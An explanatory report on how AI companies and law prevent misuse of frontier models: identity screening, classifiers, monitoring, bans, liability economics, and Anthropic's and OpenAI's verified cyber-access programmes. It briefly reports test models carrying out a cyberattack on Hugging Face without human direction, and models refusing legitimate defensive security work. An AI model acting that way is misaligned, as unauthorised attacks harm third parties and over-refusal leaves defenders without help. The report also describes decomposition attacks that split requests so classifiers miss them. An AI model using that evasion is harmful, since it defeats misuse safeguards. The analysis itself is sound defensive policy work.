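# Screening Users Beforehand or Monitoring Use Afterwards: How to Prevent Misuse of Frontier AI

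## What screening, monitoring and liability each do

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time. Companies such as Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sell access to theirs over the internet. Most customers use the models for ordinary work, but a few misuse them, which means deliberately using them to hurt other people, for instance by writing malicious software or planning violence.

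Companies and governments can try to prevent misuse at different times. Screening means checking a person's or organisation's identity, credentials, affiliation or stated purpose before granting access. Monitoring means watching what users do once they have access, through automated detection, stored logs and human review. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it happens, and criminal punishment often accompanies it.

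Sorting controls by when they apply is an established method in law and economics. *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) separates intervention before an act, after an act and after harm. A fence around a reservoir stops polluters from reaching the water. A fine for running a hotel without sprinklers applies whether or not a fire breaks out. Damages are due only once somebody is injured. Screening an AI user resembles the fence. Banning a user over a dangerous request resembles the fine, since the ban does not depend on anyone having come to harm.

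### One attempt, from sign-up to lawsuit

Suppose a man plans to break into a hospital's computer network, lock the patient records and demand a ransom. He wants an AI model to help him write the software. Several controls could stop or punish him at different stages.

| Moment | Control | Who applies it | What they have to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-up | Identity check | AI company | Documents, affiliation, stated purpose |
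| Request | Classifier | AI company | The words of the request |
| Answer | Classifier, log | AI company | The words of the answer |
| Minutes to weeks later | Human review, ban, referral to police | AI company | The account's history |
| Break-in | Criminal penalty | Police and courts | Evidence of the act |
| Locked records | Heavier penalty, damages | Courts, often at the victim's request | The harm, and proof of who caused it |

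The identity check comes first, either at sign-up or when he tries to use a more sensitive capability. According to Anthropic's help page *Identity verification on Claude*, the company requires a physical government photo ID and may also ask for a live selfie. An organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number. An outside contractor collects and holds the images. Anthropic has introduced the check for only a few uses, so many customers will never face it. Our would-be extortionist might pass it anyway, because a valid passport would confirm his name without revealing his plans for the hospital.

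*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a stricter form of screening, in which the developer first decides which uses justify access to a dangerous capability, then vets each applicant's identity and trustworthiness. The model is the know-your-customer (KYC) practice in banking, where a bank verifies a client's identity and business before and during service. For biological AI tools, *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes that universities and other research institutions vouch for their own staff. An institution that repeatedly vouched for the wrong people could lose access for everyone it employs.

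Once the man has an account and types a request, a classifier can examine it. This automated system labels a request or an answer as allowed or suspect, and may block the exchange immediately. Anthropic runs several classifiers at once, each looking for a particular kind of harm, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). If one detects a likely attempt to produce malware, the company can add instructions that steer the model's answer away from it, and in a narrow set of cases it stops the answer. OpenAI typically warns the user or blocks the response, and rarely bans accounts on this basis, according to its *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*.

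If the classifiers miss him and he gets some working code, a company that keeps logs has a second chance to notice. Anthropic summarises individual exchanges and analyses the summaries together, which can reveal a pattern that no single message would show. OpenAI sends flagged conversations to trained staff, who read them alongside the surrounding messages and the user's earlier behaviour. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that people review these conversations because automated systems may pick up a signal of concern without fully capturing intent.

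If the reviewers conclude that he has broken the rules badly enough, the company bans him. OpenAI may also close his other accounts and try to stop him from opening new ones. A ban cuts off further help, but he keeps the code he already has. That is one reason for referral, which means passing information about a user to the police or another authority. The police can search his home and arrest him, which no AI company can do. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

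The legal system provides the remaining controls. Criminal law can punish an attacker for the break-in even if he fails to lock any files, just as it punishes a person who shoots at somebody and misses. The punishment is usually more severe when the harm occurs, and the hospital and its patients can then sue for damages. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *Mapping AI Policy* that this kind of liability compensates people for past harm and also gives companies a reason to prevent future harm, since they might have to pay for it.

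### Judging the person and judging the request

An identity check and a classifier can both act before any harm occurs. A company uses an identity check to decide whether to trust a person, and a classifier to decide whether to allow a request, whoever sent it.

The difference matters because so much knowledge is dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate work and serious harm. Cold medicine raises the same problem, because pseudoephedrine clears a blocked nose and is also an ingredient for making methamphetamine. The Drug Enforcement Administration's *General Information Regarding the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005* (2006) sets out the controls that US law applies at the pharmacy counter. The buyer shows photo identification and signs a logbook. The shop may sell one person no more than 3.6 grams a day, and nobody may buy more than 9 grams at retail in 30 days. The shop keeps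 each entry for at least two years, and the police may see it. A false entry can bring five years in prison and a fine of $250,000. The pharmacist doesn't have to work out whether the customer really has a cold. The sales limit applies to every buyer, and the signature makes it possible to find the buyer later.

AI companies have a harder job because a question, unlike a physical product, has no quantity to measure. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of someone asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs the answer, but so does someone who wants to alter a virus so that it escapes the immune system. Both can ask in the same words, and any explanation a user adds in the chat could be invented. A patient attacker can also split a forbidden request into a series of harmless-looking questions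 and combine the answers, which Wybitul calls a decomposition attack.

Wybitul proposes combining the two judgments. The company would refuse sensitive questions by default and unlock them by category, asking for an identity check for moderately risky material and a biosafety certificate for the riskiest. Commercial identity checks cost under $2 a user, and Wybitul estimates that even requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of all queries. But the company would hold records linking real names to sensitive questions, which creates a risk of surveillance and leaks, and researchers in countries without a recognised certificate could be shut out.

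Feldman and colleagues would also compare what users do with what they said they would do. In their example, a researcher developing influenza vaccines generates sequences that resemble viral proteins. The system flags the sequences, a reviewer sees that they fit the declared purpose, and the work continues. If a user who had declared an interest in mitochondrial genomes generated the same sequences, the mismatch would trigger a closer review. Feldman and colleagues argue that neither identity checks nor monitoring is enough alone, because identity checks miss a user who drifts into misuse gradually, and monitoring without verified identities cannot establish who was responsible. Both this scheme and Wybitul's are proposals based more on experience from banking and other fields than on trials with AI users.

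Real-time blocking therefore falls between screening and after-the-fact enforcement. Like screening, it acts before harm, but it responds to something the user has already done. Shavell allows for such cases. When a person can commit several acts in a row, such as brandishing a gun and then firing it, the law can prevent the later act because of the earlier one. An AI company does much the same when it blocks an answer because of the request. The company need not know the user's name, and other users keep their access. But it has to decide within moments and mostly from text, so it may refuse the hospital's own security engineer, who is testing the network for weaknesses, as well as the extortionist.

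### Rare offenders and false alarms

How well any of these controls works depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of all users who intend serious harm. In a gun shop, it would be the share of customers who plan to shoot somebody, which staff cannot observe. US authorities received about 22.4 million applications for firearm transfers and permits in 2021 and denied 1.7% of them, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Background Checks for Firearm Transfers, 2021* (2025). That denial rate doesn't measure the base rate, because the checks look for legal bars to owning a gun, such as a past conviction, rather than for intent. A buyer who plans a murder but has a clean record passes the check, and some of the buyers it turns away may not intend to harm anyone.

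A false positive is a legitimate user or request that the system wrongly treats as malicious. At the gun shop, it might be a customer who shares a name and birth date with a convicted felon. When offenders are rare, false positives can easily outnumber them, even if the test is fairly good. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examined this problem for US security screening. CBS News reported its example of 10,000 workers, ten of whom are spies. By the council's estimate, a lie detector set to catch 80% of the spies would also flag 1,598 honest workers, about 200 for each of the eight spies caught. A more lenient setting would flag only 39 honest workers but miss eight of the ten spies.

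An AI classifier may be far more accurate than a lie detector, but it still has to find a small, unknown number of people in a very large population. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* shows that the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. Roughly one appeal in nine or ten succeeded, so some of the bans were wrong. The true error rate could be higher or lower than the appeals suggest, since most banned users never appealed. Not all of the banned users intended serious harm, because Anthropic also enforces commercial terms and limits on the regions it serves.

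False positives also differ in how much they harm innocent users. A blocked answer may waste a few minutes. A ban can interrupt somebody's work for as long as the appeal takes, and a mistaken referral can lead to a police visit. It therefore makes sense to let software block a single answer but require a human decision before the more serious steps. Feldman and colleagues would require a human decision before any host suspends a researcher's access.

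### What the user, the company and the victim know and can pay

The user knows more about the plan than anyone else. The extortionist, for example, knows which hospital he has chosen and why he wants the code. But he may have very little money, and he may live abroad or use a false name. Lawyers call a person judgment-proof if he can't pay the damages or fine that the harm would call for, or can't be made to pay. Honest people can be judgment-proof too. Shavell's example is the owner of a cinema where a fire could kill many people and cause losses far greater than everything the owner has. Larger damages or fines do little to deter a judgment-proof person. Prison may still deter the extortionist if the police can find him.

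The AI company sees the conversation and the account's history, and it may have the user's verified name. It does not see what the user does elsewhere, and it can only infer the user's purpose. A large AI company can usually pay much more in damages than the user can, although a sufficiently bad disaster could exceed its means too. Turning away legitimate customers loses revenue, and much of the harm from misuse falls on strangers. Both weaken the company's incentive to prevent misuse, but a notorious case could damage its reputation and bring tighter regulation.

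The company is also a gatekeeper, a third party that can stop someone else's wrongdoing by refusing service, like a pharmacist who won't hand over tablets without identification. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should make such parties liable for misconduct that they neither committed nor chiefly profited from. One common answer places responsibility on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Curl and Rozenshtein think that for intentional misuse this may be the user, who chose to do the damage, though they accept that people will disagree about who can prevent it at the lowest cost. Holding the user liable is difficult when the user has no money and no known address.

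The victim knows that harm has occurred and roughly how much. In an ordinary car accident, that is nearly enough to start a lawsuit, because the injured person can usually identify the other driver. But the hospital sees only locked files and may never learn who locked them or that an AI model helped, and the best evidence may be in the AI company's logs. Meanwhile, the hospital and its patients bear the harm. Any compensation comes later, through proceedings that can be slow, expensive and uncertain, and that some patients could not afford to begin.

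The problem is to decide which control or mix of controls suits each kind of misuse. A ransom attack from abroad and a biology question with no clear purpose may need different treatment, because the company can learn different things about the user in each case and because the harm may be harder to repair in one case than in the other.

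## The economics of acting before or after harm

Punishment after a harm can prevent it only if the offender worries about being punished before acting, so economists usually begin with the offender's decision. The standard account is Becker (1974), *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968. Becker assumed that a person commits a crime when he expects to gain more from it than from any other use of his time and money. On this view, criminals have much the same motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits, whereas other theories of the time traced crime to upbringing, disenchantment with society or even the shape of the skull.

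Let *p* be the probability that a court convicts the offender, and *f* the punishment, expressed as a sum of money. Becker writes the value of the crime to the offender as

*pU*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*U*(*Y*)

where *Y* is what he makes from the crime and *U* converts money into satisfaction, which economists call utility. He keeps *Y* less the punishment if the court convicts him, and all of *Y* otherwise. Some people are indifferent to risk, meaning that they dislike a one-in-ten chance of losing $1,000 exactly as much as a certain loss of $100. For them the expression reduces to *Y* − *pf*. If *b* is what the crime gains the offender over his best lawful alternative, the threat deters him when

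*p* × *f* > *b*

The expected sanction is the probability of punishment multiplied by its size. Suppose an attacker who plans to lock a hospital's patient records expects to gain $50,000. If courts convict one in ten such offenders, the fine must exceed $500,000 to deter the attack, but if they convict half, it must exceed only $100,000.

Becker then asked how much a society should spend on catching people. Police and courts are expensive. In 1965 the United States spent about $500 on them for each major felony reported, and about $2,000 for each person arrested. A fine costs society almost nothing beyond the expense of collecting it, because somebody else receives the money. If offenders are indifferent to risk, a government can therefore halve the probability of conviction, double the fine, deter just as many people and save money on policing. It can keep doing this until convictions are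 very rare and the fines are ruinous.

For AI misuse, that would mean no identity checks, very little monitoring and a huge penalty for the few offenders who end up in court. Becker himself recognized that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is so harsh. A more basic problem is that most offenders couldn't pay $500,000.

### When the offender cannot pay

Very large penalties stop working once they exceed what a person owns, as Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed for accidents. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like a liability of $30,000, since he loses everything either way. If *w* is the offender's wealth, the condition for deterrence becomes

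*p* × min(*f*, *w*) > *b*

where min(*f*, *w*) means whichever of the two is smaller. Give the extortionist savings of $20,000. At a one-in-ten chance of conviction, he faces an expected loss of only $2,000, whatever fine the law prescribes. Even if the police were certain to catch him, he would lose $20,000 for the sake of $50,000. No fine deters him at any probability.

The calculation assumes that the court can't recover the ransom. If it could, the extortionist would stand to lose $70,000, and fines would deter him once the chance of conviction passed about 71%. But a competent extortionist will try to hide or spend the money before the court can take it.

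Shavell mainly studied people who cause harm by carelessness, and his results apply more to AI companies than to their malicious users. Suppose an accident would cost the victims $100,000, and a $1,200 precaution would cut its probability from 5% to 3%. The precaution is worth taking because it saves the victims $2,000 on average. Strict liability makes a person pay for any harm he causes, however careful he was. If he has only $30,000, the precaution cuts his expected liability by just 2% of $30,000, or $600, so he skips it. Under a negligence rule, he owes nothing if he took proper care. The precaution then removes his entire expected liability, which is 5% of $30,000, or $1,500, so he takes it. Shavell proves more generally that under a negligence rule, some people who couldn't pay for all the harm they might do will still take proper care. This doesn't help with the extortionist who holds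 a hospital to ransom, because he can't avoid liability by being careful.

People with small savings have little reason to insure against harm they might cause. If the owner with $30,000 insures himself for $100,000, seven-tenths of his premium pays for losses he would never have borne. A government can make insurance compulsory, and the owner then has to take the full risk into account when he decides whether to carry on the activity. But he will take precautions only if the insurer can see them and adjust the premium. Otherwise he may be less careful than before, since he no longer has even his $30,000 at stake. An insurer of AI users would have to observe their intentions, which is harder than checking for a safety device.

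Another remedy is to admit only people who could pay for the damage. Shavell's example is a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars, but whose expected losses are around $100,000 because accidents are unlikely. Requiring the operator to have $2 million in assets would shut out some firms willing to pay the $100,000. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) raises the same objection to financial requirements in general, which may exclude people merely for having few assets. Requiring a large deposit from AI users would keep out students and small security firms while admitting a wealthy criminal.

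Economists long treated the "judgment-proof" injurer, who can't pay, and the "disappearing defendant", who can't be found, as the same problem, until Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan proposed distinguishing them in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*. In the condition above, a poor offender has a low *w* and an anonymous one has a low *p*. An identity check can help raise *p* by telling the police who the offender is, but it doesn't change *w*. Bigger fines can make up for a low chance of conviction, but only up to the limit of the offender's wealth.

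### What prison and bans add

Prison can still deter someone with no money. Becker measured its cost to the prisoner as the earnings he gives up plus the value he places on his lost freedom and consumption. Suppose the extortionist would think a likely sentence as bad as losing $300,000. With his $20,000, he would then have $320,000 to lose, enough to deter him once the chance of conviction passes about 16%. At a 10% chance, the expected sanction is only $32,000, which is too little to deter him.

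A prisoner also can't commit most crimes while he is locked up, even if the threat of prison didn't deter him. But the public pays for guards and buildings and gets no fine in return. Shavell, in the 2003 study, therefore recommends fining an offender as much as he can pay before resorting to prison. Imprisoning everyone who caused an ordinary car accident would be extremely expensive, and most drivers have some assets or insurance. The case for prison is much stronger for car thieves, who tend to have little money and usually get away with it.

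An AI company can ban a user in any country without going to court or seeking extradition. But a ban is often a weak punishment, because someone who can open another account in ten minutes loses only that time. A security consultant whose business depends on the model, however, may lose months of income, so the threat of a ban can weigh most heavily on people with the most legitimate work to do.

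Bans are more useful for making the crime itself less attractive. Suppose the extortionist must pay a programmer $20,000 without the model, which reduces his gain from $50,000 to $30,000. The expected sanction of $32,000, which was too small before, is now enough to deter him. For this to work, he must have no other tool that would do the job as well, and the company must be able to keep him out, which is easier if it knows who he is.

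### The certainty and the severity of punishment

In Becker's simple condition, doubling the probability of conviction, *p*, has the same effect as doubling the punishment, *f*. But people with experience of the courts have generally believed that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the punishment.

Becker cites two early statistical studies, by Smigel in 1965 and Ehrlich in 1967. Both compared American states on seven felonies, including murder, burglary and car theft. States with a higher probability of conviction had fewer offences, and so did states with heavier punishments, but the probability of conviction usually had the larger effect. A 10% increase in either generally went with a fall of less than 10% in offences.

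Becker's explanation was that criminals like risk. If courts convict 10% more people and punish each of them 10% less, an offender's average loss hardly changes, but the crime becomes less of a gamble, which makes it less attractive to someone who likes risk. Other possible explanations include that offenders don't know how long sentences are, or that they care much more about next week than about the eighth year of a prison sentence.

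Comparisons between states can also mislead. A rise in crime can overload the courts and reduce the share of offenders they convict, so a low conviction rate can be partly a result of high crime. And since researchers calculate that rate by dividing convictions by offences, a state that records too many offences will appear to have both more crime and a lower chance of conviction. Later reviews of a much larger literature, including Nagin's *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and Chalfin and McCrary's *Criminal Deterrence* (2017), still found better evidence that policing and the risk of arrest reduce crime than that longer sentences do.

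If this holds for AI misuse, reliable detection is a better investment than heavier penalties. But the research concerns arrest and conviction, and an AI company can't arrest or convict anyone. Its logs make conviction more likely only if somebody passes them to the police and the police act on them. Even then, offenders will be deterred only if they know or suspect that this happens.

The evidence comes mostly from ordinary crime, so we can learn little from it about some of the people AI companies fear most. Someone who wants to release a pathogen for ideological reasons isn't after money, and he may value the result more than his freedom. Someone who expects to die in his attack has no reason to fear a trial. A hacker who works for a government may be safe from arrest while he stays in his home country, so his *p* is close to zero, and his employer can compensate him for any losses. Threats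 of punishment do very little to deter any of them. Refusing an account or blocking an answer works on them as it does on anyone else, because it doesn't rely on fear.

### Choosing between early and late intervention

Legal scholars have studied a similar choice between regulating a dangerous activity in advance and letting victims sue afterwards. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares the two on four grounds: who knows more about the risk, whether the person responsible could pay for the harm, whether that person might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

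The people who create a risk often know more about it than the government does, which tends to favour acting after harm. Before forbidding people to leave live electric wires exposed, a government ought to know how likely somebody is to step on one, and often it doesn't. The wire's owner has a better idea, and if he expects to pay for injuries, he has a reason to use what he knows. Acting beforehand is better when the government knows more. If officials know that an insecticide causes cancer and the farmers who spray it do not, the threat of a lawsuit won't make the farmers careful, so it is better to restrict the insecticide or at least warn them.

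This argument needs care when the harm is deliberate. The extortionist knows more about his plan than anyone, but leaving the decision to him has no benefit, because he makes his money through the harm. An honest user's knowledge is useful. The hospital's own security engineer, for example, can judge better than an AI company whether a test on the network is safe, and a broad rule that blocks both men would make no use of his knowledge.

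In the ransom case, the attacker may be unable to pay damages and may escape a lawsuit, and both weigh against waiting until after the harm, as the condition for deterrence implies. These concerns are weaker when a firm uses a model to write false advertisements about a competitor. The firm can be found and has money, and the competitor will notice the advertisements and can sue. There is therefore much less need to stop the firm at sign-up.

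Waiting for harm is often cheaper as well, because most dangerous behaviour causes none. In the 2003 study, Shavell guesses that if the law punished every instance of dangerous driving and every icy pavement, the courts would have at least a thousand times as many cases as they now get from accident law. Preventing bad driving altogether would require a police officer in every car. Shavell (2012) adds that a court can afford to examine someone's behaviour more closely than a safety inspector can, because it does so only after something has gone wrong.

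AI lowers the cost of monitoring, because a classifier can read every request for very little money. Following up on its alarms remains expensive, because somebody has to read the flagged conversations, answer appeals, and compensate, or at least apologise to, the users who did nothing wrong.

*The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell 1993) classifies methods of enforcement by their timing, the kind of sanction, and who brings the case. The 2003 study uses an example to show that punishing an act can deter people who have too little money to be deterred by a penalty for the harm. An act gains a person 50 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000, so its expected harm is 100. If he pays only when harm occurs, he must own at least 500 before the expected penalty matches his gain, because 10% of 500 is 50. If he faces a certain fine of 100 for the act, he needs to own only 50,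 a tenth as much.

The example assumes that the authorities always notice the act. If they notice it one time in ten, the advantage disappears, since the person would again need 500. Acts are often harder to notice than harms. The hospital can't see the extortionist's conversation with the model, so without the AI company's monitoring nobody could punish the act.

Shavell argues that whoever already has the information should bring the case. In a car accident, that is usually the victim, and letting him keep the damages gives him a reason to come forward. When a parked car is stolen, nobody knows who took it, and the police are better at finding the thief because the search takes effort, fingerprint records and sometimes force. An AI company fits neither pattern well, because it may hold the best evidence without being the victim. Shavell expects such witnesses to be less motivated to report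 than victims, because they have suffered no loss and usually gain nothing from stopping the offender. He suggests paying rewards for information, although rewards can attract false reports.

### Using several controls together

A regulator doesn't know enough about each risk to set perfect rules, and liability deters too little when people can't pay for the harm they cause or won't be sued for it. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell models both problems and finds that using regulation and liability together is generally better than using either alone.

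Fire safety relies on both rules set beforehand and liability afterwards. The law requires restaurants to have sprinklers because inspectors can easily see them and they are fairly clearly worth having. Inspectors can't check every evening whether the cook has left oily rags in a cupboard, but the threat of a lawsuit discourages such carelessness, at least among owners with something to lose. Sprinklers still offer some protection when the other owners are careless. Checking that an AI user has a real name and a real employer is similar to requiring sprinklers. The rule is simple to state and verify, but it leaves a great deal of behaviour to other controls.

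Uncertainty about the courts is another reason to combine safety rules with liability. Under a negligence rule, companies have to guess how much care a judge will consider sufficient, and some will guess too low. A safety rule that applies in advance can correct this by setting a minimum. Because the threat of a lawsuit still encourages care above that minimum, the rule can be less strict than it would need to be without lawsuits. Compulsory checks could likewise be lighter for an AI company that faced a real prospect of paying damages.

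Mookherjee and Png (1992), in *Monitoring vis-a-vis Investigation in Enforcement of Law*, study how to divide enforcement effort between routine monitoring and investigation. A traffic patrol, for example, monitors whichever drivers happen to pass, so it can't concentrate on the worst offences. A detective can spend a month on a fatal crash and ignore a scratched bumper. If every offence came to light and investigations were cheap, the authorities could rely on investigation alone. When some offences go unreported or investigating them costs too much, Mookherjee and Png conclude that the authorities should use monitoring for small offences, with penalties that rise with the seriousness of the offence. For large offences, they should use investigation, more often the more serious the offence, and impose the highest penalty available.

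This advice applies to AI because many offences go unreported. Hospitals report ransom attacks, but nobody reports a stranger's failed attempts to get malware from a chatbot. Only the provider can see those attempts, and there are too many to investigate one by one. A company that followed the advice would use automated detection for minor cases, first warning users and later suspending them, and reserve its human investigators for the few accounts that might do serious damage. The advice doesn't fit perfectly, because Mookherjee and Png have fines in mind and a company can't fine its users. Its most severe penalty is a ban, so serious cases still depend on the police.

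### When a check is worth its cost

The remaining question is whether to add screening when some monitoring is already in place. A simple comparison of costs and benefits can at least show what the answer depends on. Screening is worthwhile if

*m* × *s* × *H* × (1 − *d*) > *c* + *q* × *v*

The left side is the harm that screening prevents, averaged over all users. The right side is the cost of screening per user. The values below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real AI service.

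| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| *m* | Share of users who intend serious harm (the base rate) | 1 in 100,000 |
| *s* | Share of those offenders whom screening stops | 50% |
| *H* | Harm that one offender would do | $1 million |
| *d* | Share of that harm that monitoring would avert anyway | 0 |
| *c* | Cost of checking one user, including the loss of privacy | $2 |
| *q* | Share of legitimate users whom screening wrongly excludes | 1% |
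| *v* | What each of them loses | $200 |

A service with a million users would have ten offenders. Screening would stop five of them and prevent $5 million of harm. The checks would cost $2 million and shut out about 10,000 legitimate users, who would lose a total of $2 million. The benefits of screening, at $5 per user, would therefore exceed its costs, at $4 per user, though it would turn away about 2,000 innocent people for each offender it stopped.

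If monitoring would have averted 80% of the harm anyway, screening prevents only the remaining fifth. That benefit is worth $1 a user, which is less than screening costs. In this example, screening stops being worthwhile once monitoring can avert more than 20% of the harm. But if each offender could do $1 billion of damage and monitoring would avert none of it, the benefit of screening is $5,000 a user, far more than the cost of any plausible inconvenience.

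| Change from the example values | Benefit per user | Cost per user | Worth screening? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5 | $4 | Yes |
| Monitoring would avert 80% of the harm | $1 | $4 | No |
| Each offender would do $1 billion of harm | $5,000 | $4 | Yes |
| $1 billion of harm, but one offender in 100 million users | $5 | $4 | Yes, just |
| Each excluded user loses $20,000 | $5 | $202 | No |

The last row describes a case such as a researcher who has to abandon a project because she can't get access. The same check can be worth applying to a casual user but not to a professional. A company can also make this calculation separately for each capability instead of for the whole service. Hardly anyone could do $1 billion of harm with help on an essay, so the company doesn't need to ask for a passport before giving that help.

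The cost *c* should include users' loss of privacy. Wybitul's price of just under $2 for a commercial identity check would use up nearly all of the $2 in the example before counting any risk of a leak. The share stopped, *s*, should include offenders who never apply because they don't want to show a passport, but not those who take their plan to another tool. An identity check on its own may stop far fewer than half of offenders, since many people with bad intentions have valid documents.

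The value of *d* depends on which offenders each control catches. If the people who fail an identity check are mostly clumsy beginners, monitoring would probably have caught them too, and screening adds little. If monitoring tends to miss patient attackers who split their requests into harmless pieces, and a credential check would have turned some of them away, *d* is low for the attackers that screening would stop. An average across all offenders could be misleading in both cases.

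The inequality also omits screening's deterrent effect. A verified name makes later punishment more likely, which raises *p* for everyone who passes the check and may deter offenders among them from making harmful requests. The effect is strongest on people whom the police can reach and who have something to lose, and it is close to zero for a hacker protected by a foreign government.

An AI company might not count harm to strangers in full, as the inequality does. If the company expected to bear only a tenth of the harm, the check in the first example would be worth 50 cents a user to it, and it wouldn't pay $2. This is part of the case for making developers liable.

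Some of these quantities are fairly easy to find out. A company can look up the price of an identity check. It can study appeals and re-examine a sample of refusals to estimate how many legitimate users it excludes, and it can ask those users what they lost. The share of harm that monitoring prevents is much harder to measure, because the company doesn't know what it missed. It could hire testers to imitate attackers, but real attackers may behave differently.

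The hardest values to estimate are *m* and *H*, at least for the worst kinds of misuse. Offenders conceal their intentions, so the number of banned accounts is not a reliable measure of how many users intend harm. There is also no record from which to estimate the size or frequency of disasters that have never happened. If *H* is $1 billion per offender and the other values are the same as in the first example, screening pays for itself if more than one user in 125 million intends such harm. No company can measure a rate that low, so for the gravest risks the decision to screen depends on judgment about what a malicious person could do with the model.

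## Verified access to cyber capabilities at Anthropic and OpenAI

The hospital's security engineer and the extortionist may both ask an AI model for an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. The engineer wants to prove that the flaw is dangerous so that somebody will pay to fix it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) says that even someone who only asks a model to find vulnerabilities in code may intend either to repair them or to break in.

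AI companies that can't tell defenders from attackers have tended to refuse both. Anthropic's generally available models block most cyber work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), although anyone can still use them to review code or fix known problems. By August 2026, many defenders were facing high refusal rates from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In July 2026, models OpenAI was testing planned and carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company, without human direction. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models against the attack, but they refused, so it turned to an open Chinese model.

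Anthropic and OpenAI now relax these safeguards for customers who can show who they are and what work they do.

### What a credential tells the company

To separate defenders from attackers, the company needs some fact about the sender that is more often true of defenders. Suppose that one in 100 people who ask for a working exploit is an attacker, and that 60% of the legitimate users can show a professional credential but only 2% of the attackers can. Among the people with a credential, about one in 3,000 is then an attacker. These figures are invented, but they show how much a credential check can reduce the share of attackers even when some of them pass it. Requiring a credential would also turn away about 40 legitimate users for every attacker, because many legitimate users don't have one.

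A credential is informative only if attackers find it harder to get. In the 1970s the economist Michael Spence analysed a similar problem in hiring, where an employer can't observe ability directly but may learn something from a degree, provided that able people find degrees easier to earn. Economists call the degree a signal of type. Let *a* be what access to the model is worth to an applicant, and *k* what it costs him to meet the company's requirements. The requirements separate the two groups if

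*k* < *a* for professionals, and *k* > *a* for impostors

The extortionist in the earlier example would have to pay a programmer $20,000 if he couldn't use the model, so access is worth $20,000 to him. If a convincing false identity as a security firm would cost him $40,000, he won't bother creating one. An established firm already has the certificates and client references, so its application may take only an afternoon.

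Cybersecurity suits this approach unusually well because much of the profession's work leaves a public record. Researchers receive credit in the CVE system, a public catalogue of known software flaws, and security testers take practical exams for certificates that a company can look up.

The condition does not hold for some of the most dangerous attackers. A government's hacking unit might value access at millions of dollars and could afford to set up a real company with real employees. Certificates also measure skill, so a corrupt tester can earn one as easily as an honest one.

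### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic was much more restrictive at first. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at finding and exploiting security flaws for general release. It gave the model only to organisations that secure critical software, through Project Glasswing. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reported that there were about 40 of these organisations. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reported about 50, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, and said that the 150 added in June included power, water and healthcare enterprises.

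Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says that the company had not yet developed safeguards robust enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that had. Anthropic later released Claude Fable 5, which made the model widely available but blocked dual-use cyber work.

Meanwhile, the separate Cyber Verification Program gave vetted security teams fewer interruptions on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October 2026, Anthropic combined the two programmes into one with three tiers. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

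| Tier | Work it covers | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

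For Defense Access, applicants pass Anthropic's usual identity check and describe their security work, and organisations also attest to basic protections for their accounts.

Red Team Access requires evidence that the applicant does this kind of work. An established testing firm can offer a recent CVE credit or a recognised accreditation in its own name. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates, and a recent client reference, contract or test report. An in-house team must document its company's security programme and its own work, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough, because Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently.

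Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they have permission to test critical systems, and must explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government, though its help pages don't explain what the government checks or whether it can veto an applicant. For current models, members of Project Glasswing move into this tier without a new review.

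An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives reasons for rejecting an organisation even when its identity is clear. Anthropic considers whether a government could compel the organisation to hand over its access, and it is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. These checks address what might happen to the capability after approval, which even a well-intentioned applicant may not be able to control.

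Every tier prohibits some activities, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and damage to the physical world. Anthropic also prohibits any request with stated malicious intent, but attackers can evade this rule by hiding their intent. Approval changes only the cyber safeguards, so a verified penetration tester gets no extra help with biology.

Anthropic continues to monitor approved customers. They must let Anthropic retain their data, and human reviewers can examine conversations that its automated systems flag. But organisations that already have an exemption from data retention for the Fable or Mythos models can use the programme for internal work with zero data retention, which means Anthropic does not store their prompts and outputs. Eligible organisations will later be able to keep the logs in cloud storage that they control. Until then, exempt customers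 can work under the more permissive safeguards without leaving a record for reviewers to search, so Anthropic relies much more on having chosen them well.

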